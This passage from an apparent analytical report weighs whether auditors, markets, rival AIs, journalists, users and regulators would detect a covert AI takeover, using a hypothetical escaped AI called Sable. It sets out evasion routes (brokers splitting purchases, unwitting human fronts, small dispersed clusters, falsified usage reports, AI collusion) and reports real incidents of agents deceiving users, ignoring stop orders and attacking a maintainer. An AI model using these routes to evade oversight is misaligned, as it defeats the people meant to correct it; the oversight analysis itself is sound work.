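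People noticed signs of Madoff's fraud early. In 1992 the SEC suspected two accountants of running a Ponzi scheme and found that they had passed all the money to Madoff. Madoff returned the money, and SEC staff did not check whether it came from other clients. In 1996 a bank saw money circulating between Madoff and another customer, closed Madoff's account and reported the transfers. Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, worked out that nobody could earn Madoff's reported returns with it. He took his findings to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 sent it a memorandum with about 30 warning signs. Two financial publications had printed skeptical articles in 2001.

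Detection failed at attribution, because somebody had to establish that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, rather than being lucky or illegally trading ahead of his other customers. The SEC could have settled the matter by checking his holdings with the clearing house, which records who owns which shares. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number there, and he later said he had expected to be caught within days. They did not follow it up, and the SEC closed the case after Madoff agreed to register as an investment adviser. The SEC's inspector general later found that the staff had too little experience of such frauds and had accepted Madoff's answers too readily. Some had also distrusted Markopolos, who worked for a competitor and might have wanted a reward.

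Others had reached the right conclusion but acted only to protect themselves. JPMorgan Chase held Madoff's main account for more than twenty years. In October 2008 its London staff told the British authorities that his returns looked too good to be true, and the bank withdrew most of its own money from funds that invested with him. It made no such report in the United States, and in 2014 it paid $1.7 billion to settle criminal charges over its failures. The fraud ended because clients asked during the financial crisis for about $7 billion that Madoff did not have, not because anyone had caught him. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities.

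The Madoff case shows that institutional failures can depend on one another. His reputation misled many people at once, and investors were reassured that the SEC had looked at him and found nothing. But one well-known failure does not establish how often institutions fail, and people remember this one because it was so extreme.

### Whether an AI would be easier to catch

An AI might well keep better books than Madoff did, because it could keep thousands of false documents consistent with each other, while human fraudsters forget which lie they told to whom. According to ACFE, 84 percent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral warning sign, such as living beyond their means, and an AI would be less likely to show such signs. But even perfectly consistent false books would conflict with an accurate outside record that the AI could not change. If Madoff's paperwork had been flawless, the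 clearing house would still have had no shares for him. An AI would have to corrupt the outside record too, or rely on nobody asking for it, which worked for Madoff for a long time.

It is less clear how much an AI would gain from having few human accomplices. ACFE gives the same median duration, 12 months, for frauds with one, two, and three or more perpetrators, even though larger groups have more people who could talk. Accomplices can also cover for each other, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that working alone makes a fraud last longer.

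Colleagues may matter more than accomplices in exposing fraud. Employees supply over half of the tips, and an AI running on hidden chips would have no coworkers to become suspicious of it. It would still have customers and suppliers, who could complain if it cheated them or failed to deliver what it had sold.

The skeptics' best argument is that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or own a company in its own name. To hold ordinary assets it must use a person or a company, and banks expect to find a person behind a company. Each of these people is a potential witness who can get greedy, grow uneasy or talk to the police.

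North Korea has had a similar problem. It sends computer programmers to earn money at foreign companies, which could not lawfully hire them under their real names. The programmers use stolen identities and rely on people in the United States to receive their work laptops and keep them running. In October 2023, investigators found more than 90 laptops in the home of one such helper, an Arizona woman. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, her scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

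So the front was a weak point, as the skeptics would predict. But by then the scheme had been running for about three years, and hundreds of employers had hired people who were using false identities. Investigators also knew that North Korea ran such schemes, so they had a suspect in mind, which they would not have if the remote worker were an AI.

A front doesn't need to know who is in charge, either. Suppose someone forwards parcels or signs company papers for an employer she has never met. If she grew suspicious, she would probably guess that he was a human criminal. She could report him, and the police could shut down that account without suspecting an AI. If Sable had many such go-betweens, each unaware of the others, it could probably keep operating after losing one.

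The need for fronts becomes a greater obstacle as the AI's holdings grow. Renting a few machines might require one stolen identity, but a data center requires land, a power connection, permits and contractors who expect to meet someone in person. So auditors and banks are more likely to come across an AI that builds up large assets of its own than one that stays small. They are least likely to come across an AI that secretly misuses its developer's computers, because it opens no account and buys nothing.

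## Markets and competitors

Auditors and banks look for irregularities because a client or the law requires it. A market can expose a hidden buyer even when nobody is looking for one. If somebody buys a lot of copper, sellers run down their stocks and charge more for what is left. Other buyers then have to pay the higher price, and some will want to know why it rose.

### Prices and scarce goods

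Market participants are sometimes very good at noticing when someone is building up a large position. In 1979 the Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought so much silver that the price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of the year to almost $50 in January 1980. Other silver traders knew who was buying, and the exchanges changed their rules to restrict further purchases.

Traders can see a share price rise without knowing who is buying. In early 2021, shares in the media company ViacomCBS more than doubled in under three months. Much of the demand came from one firm, Archegos Capital Management, which had arranged for several banks to hold shares and pass the gains and losses on to it. Each bank could see its own arrangement but not the others'. Hardly anyone knew the full reason for the rise until that March, when Archegos ran out of money and its banks lost more than $10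 billion. An AI could hide its purchases in the same way by dividing them among several brokers, and it would need no more skill than Archegos had.

Chips would be harder to buy unnoticed than shares because so few companies sell them. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, covers just five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for most of the world's AI computing power. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A newcomer who placed a large order would therefore stand out to the seller.

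Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, describes a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was for 2,400 chips, slightly more than the 2,000 on which Sable runs. It was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. A seller may therefore look closely at an order of that size, but Epoch still counts these chips among those that smugglers allegedly got into China.

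A curious chip seller would be much more likely to notice signs of a covert AI takeover than someone watching chip prices. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Buyers in such a market expect shortages and high prices, and can attribute them to this growth.

Short sellers have a financial reason to question a company's explanations. Dyck and colleagues credit them with detecting about one in seven of the frauds that the study traced to someone outside management. But short sellers need a listed company whose shares will fall when the truth comes out, and a hidden AI has no shares. They might still discover a hidden AI indirectly, for instance by asking why a cloud company was earning so little from so many machines.

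### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a newer chip that performs twice as many operations per second counts as two. The largest AI data center by this measure in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for the computing hardware. It also estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold across the whole market by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running.

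The table compares hidden clusters of several sizes with these figures. It treats Sable's chips as H100s and assumes that each H100-equivalent needs about 0.84 kilowatts, as at Colossus 2. Older chips would need more power per H100-equivalent.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Colossus 2 | Share of all computing power sold by end of 2025 | Power for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
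| 2,000 (Sable) | 0.14% | 0.01% | 1.7 MW |
| 20,000 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 17 MW |
| 118,000 | 8% | 0.6% | 100 MW |
| 1,475,000 | 100% | 7.4% | 1,246 MW |

Sable's cluster would not show up in any market statistic. The shares in the third column are too high for late 2026, because the total has kept growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or about a Sable's worth of computing power every two hours. Sable's electricity use would also be unremarkable, since 1.7 megawatts is roughly what 1,300 American homes use.

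In the third row, a cluster in its own building would start to attract attention. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images, and it can often estimate their power from the cooling equipment on the roof. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Outsiders can still learn a fair amount about sites around that size. For example, Epoch has estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

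An AI could avoid this by dividing its chips among many small sites or by using part of a large site that belongs to someone else. Epoch AI says its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, the estimate could therefore be off by several hundred megawatts in either direction, so satellite images would not help anyone find a few thousand misused chips there. Epoch also estimates that the tracked sites held only about 26 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. Most of the rest probably belongs to well-known companies, but outsiders cannot tell which buildings it is in.

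Chip smuggling is the nearest thing to a real test, because it involves people accumulating computing power in secret. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock, or 330 times Sable's cluster. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 of these chips, although prosecutors have not proved most of these cases in court and some of the chips may never have arrived.

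Epoch had to assume a detection rate, so its estimate can't support the conclusion that institutions notice a little under half of such activity. It used a wide range centered on 25 percent, which it chose partly by looking at research on corporate fraud. A second calculation, which multiplies the number of Chinese chip dealers by what each might sell, gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. This somewhat supports the total, but both numbers are very uncertain.

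The trade did leave traces in records that the smugglers could not make consistent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also traced diverted chips in open records and thinks the true volume is higher than it found.

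Skeptics can fairly point out that people discovered this trade while it was going on. But the investigators already knew whom to suspect, as with North Korea's programmers. The smugglers also created a market where an AI could buy chips. In 2024 a dealer told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips.

### The argument from interest rates

Financial markets might give a different kind of warning. Investors have a lot of money at stake in what the world will be like in thirty years. If many of them expected AI to transform or end the world, they would trade on that expectation, and some prices should move.

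Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the price to watch is the real interest rate, the interest rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that time. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer higher interest.

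In a simple textbook model, the relation is roughly

r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. Suppose *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1. With growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, the rate rises to 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but the yearly chance of extinction is 10 percent, the rate is 13 percent.

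No rich country has had real rates like these over a long period. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues calculate from their historical data that this rate would correspond to growth of about 2.6 percent a year, but they warn against taking the figure seriously. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the argument in a forum post, they concluded that either advanced AI was further away than many people thought or markets were badly wrong.

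There is reasonable evidence for both parts of the mechanism. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Share prices would be a poorer guide than real interest rates, partly because growth and extinction affect them in opposite directions and partly because the company that builds the AI might not be listed.

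*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, with an average decline that exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. The decline was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors therefore seem to respond to news about AI, but yields moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted.

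Taken at face value, the fall could mean that each release made investors slightly less worried about extinction or slightly more pessimistic about growth. Investors might instead expect AI to enrich people who save most of their income, or to improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the fall harder to interpret, because it reports that yields fell after companies released models that they kept under their own control but rose after releases that anyone could download. If economists cannot agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, a change in rates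 is a weak warning sign.

Market prices would not reveal a covert takeover that no trader suspected, because prices reflect what traders believe. Bond prices on the morning after Sable's overnight test would be the same as if the test had not happened. A low interest rate is evidence that investors do not expect a catastrophe, but one could still be in preparation.

Even a trader who suspected a takeover would have trouble profiting from it. Suppose she expects one in ten years and bets that interest rates will rise. She makes money only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. If they never do, she may lose money for ten years before the takeover kills her and everyone else. Other people would also learn very little from her bet, because in the simple model rates could equally well rise because investors had become optimistic about growth.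 However, suspicion could spread quickly through markets once somebody had made it public.

### Rival companies

Competitors know far more about AI than bond traders do, and they have a commercial reason to watch one another, since a company that falls behind loses customers and staff. A company can buy access to a rival's model and test it on the day of its release, read the rival's job advertisements, and interview people who want to leave the rival. It also bids for the same chips and electricity, so it often learns that a rival has bought them. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI, acting to protect its own business, said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own models.

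This gives rivals a good chance of noticing that another company's AI has suddenly become much more capable. They would be less likely to notice that the AI has the wrong goals, which its owners might also miss. They would probably try to copy the AI. They would also have little reason to watch a hidden cluster that doesn't belong to a competitor.

Competitors exposed few of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. They may have noticed more than they reported. But a company that reports a rival has an obvious motive to exaggerate, which helps explain why some SEC staff distrusted Markopolos.

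A competitor would have a stronger motive if it were a victim. Sable spends months sabotaging other AI companies, whose engineers would certainly notice their training runs failing. But training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips and bad data. The engineers would look for those first, and if they ruled them out, they might suspect a foreign intelligence service. To see that all the companies were having the same failures, they would need to tell each other about them, which companies do not like to do with competitors.

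### Rival AIs and collusion

By the time an AI is capable of a takeover, other companies will probably have AIs that are nearly as capable. Those AIs could search logs and payment records far faster than a human investigator, and they might recognize tricks that people would miss. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist before a full superintelligence does, and that the superintelligence might struggle to defeat so many of them.

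Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity would not know how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on its side. The AIs could then coordinate among themselves and leave people out. An AI that found traces of Sable would have no particular reason to tell its owners, and might do better to ask Sable for a share of whatever it gained.

Kraus replies that aligning AI systems may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. The second point matters more here, because detection may need only one informant. Suppose that 20 AIs each find good evidence of the takeover, and that each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

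The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption of independence. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same choice, so they may be little more useful than a single informant. If only five companies have models capable of finding the evidence, and all copies of a model act alike, the chance drops to about 41 percent. It drops further if the companies train their models in similar ways and so give them similar faults. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a shared failure because they think current methods cannot reliably produce the goals that developers want.

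Collusion would also be difficult, though. Misaligned AIs would not necessarily want the same things, and an AI that exposed a rival might gain its owners' trust and remove a competitor. Each would also have to find out whether another AI was willing to conspire, and might approach one that would report it. The possibility of collusion is a reason not to count on rival AIs as allies merely because there are many of them, but it does not show that they would all stay silent. Whether they would depends largely on how often alignment works and how similar its failures are, which is a question about AI training that markets and competition cannot settle.

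### Growth inside one company

Most of the signals discussed so far come from an AI's dealings with the outside world, such as buying chips, selling a product or interfering with somebody else's business. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how an AI could become powerful while doing very little of this.

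AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before selling them. The most valuable use is probably AI research, since skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. Better AI then helps to produce still better AI, so the leading company may pull further ahead. It then has a reason to release less, because competitors can learn from a public model what is possible. Stix and colleagues fear that a company might unknowingly assign this research to a "scheming" AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals. The AI could gain access to more and more of the company's resources just by doing the research it was assigned.

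Outsiders would lose much of the evidence they normally rely on if an AI company's progress came from better software instead of more chips. An AI's abilities depend on how much computing power it has and how efficiently its software uses that power. If a company with 100,000 chips makes its software three times as efficient, it can do what previously took 300,000. It can do this without ordering more chips from Nvidia, using more electricity, or constructing a new building that would appear in satellite images. If it also keeps the improved model to itself, rivals can't test it.

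Research needs computing power too, because researchers must test their ideas. This limits how far software can improve on a fixed number of chips, but the largest companies already have a great many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that 1 million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. One percent of OpenAI's computing power would be more than eight times what Sable had.

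In 2025, Stix and colleagues could cite Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. AI companies' 2026 reports of research led by their own models make the first step of the argument more credible, because they suggest that the companies are handing this work over to AI. The reports do not establish the later steps. People can still choose the projects and check the results when a model does much of the research, and the companies are still disclosing their progress. But outsiders depend on the companies' own measurements, which the companies could stop publishing.

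The hardware figures for 2026 also suggest that better software has not freed AI companies from having to buy more chips. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies would hardly spend so much if better software were an adequate substitute. For now, rapid progress still involves very large purchases that anyone can see.

When a company buys more chips and its next model is much better, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from the chips and how much from research done by an AI. Even counting chips can be misleading. Epoch found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power by the usual measure grew 2.6 times. An outsider who tracked only the usual measure would have missed much of the growth.

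People inside the company would be better placed to notice. Its researchers compete for computing time, and a team whose experiments are repeatedly delayed will ask who is using the machines. If an AI allocates the time and writes the usage reports, the team may get a plausible but false answer. They could check it against the machines' own records, unless the AI also controls those.

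## Journalists, whistleblowers and regulators

A researcher who found an AI secretly using her company's machines could tell a reporter or a government agency. Many people expect that someone always will. Secrets that thousands of people share tend to come out, so a covert takeover, as a very large secret, should too.

### The argument that large secrets leak

The best-known mathematical version of this argument comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, *N* people keep a secret, and each has the same small chance *p* of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by mistake. A single leak exposes the conspiracy. The chance that at least one person leaks in a year is

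φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret comes out within *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. For each, he assumed that exposure was at least 50% likely by the time it happened, and calculated *p* from that. PRISM, the mass-surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, lasted about six years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which had 30,000 staff. This gives a leak rate of about 4 per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same rate. Flawed forensic work at the FBI, which had about 500 forensic staff, gives a rate 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest rate, to favor the conspirators.

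If 2,521 people know a secret, the chance of exposure is about 1 percent a year, or about 5 percent over five years. If 411,000 people know, the size of NASA's peak workforce, the chance passes 95 percent in under four years.

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that the formula holds only if φ stays constant, but Grimes had also used it for conspiracies whose members die off. In some of his graphs, the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A critic writing for Little Atoms found the same mistake by simulating the model. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φt with ∫φ dt, the total of φ over the years so far. He kept his conclusions, which was reasonable because they concerned conspiracies of constant size.

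A smaller problem remained after the correction. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1 per unit of time, so the estimated time to exposure for a very large conspiracy depends on the unit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks and gives a secret shared by 2.1 million telecoms employees a 95 percent chance of coming out within 20 weeks. At the same leak rate, using years instead raises that time to about three years. For a few thousand people or fewer, the unit makes almost no difference.

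Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises more serious objections. Grimes took his leak rate from secrets that came out, so it suffers from a selection effect. The cases also have little in common. Researchers published papers on the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was under way, whereas Snowden took enormous risks to reveal PRISM. None of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator, a point Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith. They came across the wrongdoing through their work.

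Hagen also disputes the headcounts. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as if they knew about PRISM, which lowers the estimated leak rate and so favors the conspirators. But he also counted all 411,000 people at NASA as if they would have known about a hoax, when Hagen thinks perhaps a few hundred would have been in a position to reveal it. Overcounting the people who could reveal the hoax makes exposure look more likely, which can cancel out the effect of the lower leak rate. These objections undermine most of the support for Grimes's exact numbers, though a secret is still harder to keep when more people know it.

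### When the conspirators are copies of an AI

An AI might need very few helpers who know what it is doing. Grimes counts only people who know about the deception, which excludes someone who forwards parcels for what she believes is a human fraudster, because she doesn't know about the takeover. If ten people do know and must keep quiet for the three years that Sable needs, the chance that the secret comes out is 0.01 percent at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 0.7 percent at his highest. With a hundred people, the range is 0.1 to 7 percent.

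These figures are probably too low, because they come from government employees with careers to protect, while an AI's helpers might be strangers it had paid or blackmailed. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members risk little and gain a lot by leaving. A helper who learned that her employer was an AI planning to seize power would have an excellent reason to defect, since the takeover would harm her too. An AI would therefore do better to tell its helpers nothing about its plans.

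Most of the participants would be copies of the AI. If the copies share a goal, none of them gains anything by defecting. But *p* also includes mistakes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies that would all make the same deliberate choice can still differ in what they accidentally reveal. If a copy gave something away in one conversation in a million, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one slip in three million conversations. An AI that talks to the public all day would therefore have more chances to give itself away than a small spy ring.

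Current AI systems sometimes reveal their own misbehavior. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected hundreds of users' reports of AI misbehavior, and in several, the AI admitted what it had done when the user confronted it. One agent pretended to be a more capable model for seven hours before it confessed.

People would still have to believe a confession. Chatbots produce many false statements, so a user who read that an AI was planning a takeover might well dismiss it as fiction. Hagen makes a similar point about human confessions, which he says seldom settle anything. He mentions, without endorsing their claims, a few men who have said they played some part in the killings of John F. Kennedy or Martin Luther King. Following another philosopher, David Coady, he adds that a conspiracy can succeed even if it comes out later. For example, if an AI needed three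 years to take over, a leak in the fourth year would come too late to stop it.

Grimes's model leaves out everyone outside the conspiracy, including journalists. The press exposed about 13 percent of the large frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced to someone outside management, and in 2026 a newspaper reported one unauthorized AI action before Google confirmed it. Outsiders can also learn things without an informant. In March 2026, according to Bollinger and colleagues, the public learned of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview weeks before the company announced it, because Anthropic had left internal material in an unsecured data store. But this was a human mistake, and the material described a new AI model in terms that would interest any technology reporter. The Tuskegee papers were also public, but they caused no scandal until someone inside the health service who thought the study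 was wrong went to the press.

### What users notice

Working with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find AI misbehavior by reading what people post online. They wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory tests can be artificial and models may recognize them. They searched X and found about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either a picture or a link to a chatbot conversation.

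A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored it out of 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to assume an ordinary error if it was unsure whether an AI had schemed. A score of 5 meant the post contained clear evidence of misbehavior, though the evidence might be partial or the matter minor. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and they described 698 separate incidents.

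Nobody checked all 698 incidents by hand. The researchers tested Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two human experts also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined score at 0.77. But the researchers had picked Claude from nine models because it did best on these same posts, so 0.77 may overstate how well it would agree with experts on other posts. The test also could not show whether screenshots were genuine. The scoring instructions penalized likely fakes and jokes, and the researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but they acknowledge that some of the reports may be false.

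Many of the incidents are less sinister than the study's title suggests, because the count includes open disobedience as well as deception. One agent with access to a user's email kept deleting messages after repeated orders to stop, and the user would almost certainly have noticed. About three quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum, and none scored 9. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This incident is better documented than most because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions.

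Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The posts alone don't show whether AI systems misbehaved more often, people used more agents, or users got better at documenting what they saw.

Skeptics can take some encouragement from the study. Users noticed hundreds of incidents without being asked to look, much as employees notice fraud while doing their jobs. Public posts are also available within minutes, while databases that depend on news stories can take weeks or months to add an incident. But people post only about what they have noticed. According to one post, xAI's chatbot Grok had spent months inventing ticket numbers, deadlines and review teams for a user's suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia. That incident is in the data because the user eventually confronted Grok, and a deception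 that no user questioned would be missing.

The method also depends on an AI having users. A customer of Galvanic might post a screenshot of something odd that Sable did on the company's network. The copy running on 2,000 hidden chips has no customers, or none who know they are dealing with an AI.

### Public records that nobody checks for signs of AI

Bollinger and colleagues looked for traces that do not depend on users. They describe two kinds of AI that outsiders might need to detect. One, like Sable, is a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. The other is an AI that an institution has deliberately put in charge of something important. In their example, a defense ministry uses an AI to manage its supplies, and the AI pursues efficiency so aggressively that it gradually departs from what the commanders want. It gives plausible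 explanations whenever anyone asks, and after six months the armed forces depend on it too much to change course easily.

They think institutions should prepare for the second kind first, because today's AI systems already have the abilities it needs. But it is closer to the passive loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes than to a covert takeover. Everyone knows the defense ministry's AI is running, and it does not escape or steal anything. People only fail to see how far its decisions have drifted from their own.

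They list twelve traces, drawn from their interviews and a review of earlier work, and rate how feasible and useful it would be for outsiders to observe each one. The table gives six of them.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post online | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run large AI models | Medium | High |
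| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Nonstop activity at inhuman speed | Medium | Low |

Nonstop activity is weak evidence of an escape because it is easy to mimic. Copies of the AI on other machines would be much better evidence, but outsiders can rarely see them. Cloud companies could see them, and so could regulators if the law gave them access to those companies' data.

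The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic. Only a few cloud companies run the most capable models, so an agent that relies on such a model must keep sending requests to one of those companies. Bollinger and colleagues claim that outsiders can monitor these requests without privileged access. This seems optimistic, since they also write that it is the cloud companies who can see the traffic. They acknowledge that outsiders see less as AI systems move from the cloud to private machines. The method would not work against Sable, which steals its own weights and runs on its own chips.

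They argue that public sources contain signals "that current AI safety approaches are not looking for". People who investigate governments and companies already know how to read purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings, but do not treat these records as relevant to AI. In the defense ministry example, a reader of such records might see orders going to fewer and fewer suppliers, spending that no longer matches the official strategy, or a series of contract changes that each give the AI a little more to do.

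Looking for signs of a takeover might help a great deal, as looking for fraud did with Arthur Andersen's former clients. But those investigators knew what accounting fraud looks like. A ministry under an AI's influence may buy from fewer suppliers, but a ministry may also do so because a new minister prefers them or because a competitor went bankrupt, and no confirmed case shows how to tell the difference. An analyst who started looking would probably find many suspicious changes and have trouble attributing any of them to an AI.

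### What developers must tell regulators

Regulators can demand information that outsiders never see. But under the new AI laws they mostly wait for developers to report, and Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028.

| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | When a hidden AI would trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | When it causes such harm and the developer connects the harm with its model |
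| California's frontier-AI law | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring | When the developer discovers the injury or the deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Much the same incidents as in California | As in California, but with a shorter deadline |
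| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | Developers that the law covers | No incident is necessary | When an independent auditor finds signs of it |

Whether Galvanic would have to report Sable's escape depends on the wording of the law. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and for a long time Sable's escape injures nobody. The clause on deception fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Sable does roughly this on the night it escapes. Galvanic would then have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, compared with 72 hours in New York. If somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious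 injury, California would require Galvanic to alert an authority within 24 hours.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also centers on harm. However, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere. Of all these rules, this one describes Sable's escape most directly.

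In each case the deadline starts only when the developer finds out about the incident. Galvanic's engineers were pleased with the overnight test, so no deadline would have started. A reporting duty can speed up the response once a developer notices a problem, but it does not make the developer notice one. The duties also do not apply to the bank or the cloud company whose records might contain evidence. The deadlines may also be too long. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the EU's range from 2 to 15 days, while an effective emergency response might need the information within hours or minutes.

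California requires its largest AI developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the AI they use internally, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. This is relevant to the danger that Stix and colleagues describe, in which an AI grows powerful inside one company while outsiders see little. But the company writes the assessment, perhaps with help from the AI in question, so an AI that had fooled its developer would get a favorable assessment.

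### Protection for people who speak up

Worried employees do not have to wait for their company to reach a conclusion, so it also matters what the same laws offer them, especially since people who expose corporate fraud often suffer for it.

California's frontier-AI law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also set up a channel for anonymous reports. But the first person to see a trace of a hidden AI might be an accounts clerk puzzled by a cloud bill or a technician who finds a machine running when it should be idle. California's general whistleblower law would protect them if they reported a crime, but a strange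 bill may not look like a crime. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

New York's general labor law is broader in that it protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential channel for reporting them. An employee in the EU has the strongest claim to protection if she can point to a breach. She may find that hard if her company has followed every rule but its AI is deceiving everyone.

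These protections make speaking up less risky, which in Pigden's terms makes a secret more defectible. They would work best in the situation that Bostrom's critics often imagine, where somebody at the company sees the danger but the managers want to carry on. They do much less if nobody at the company suspects anything.

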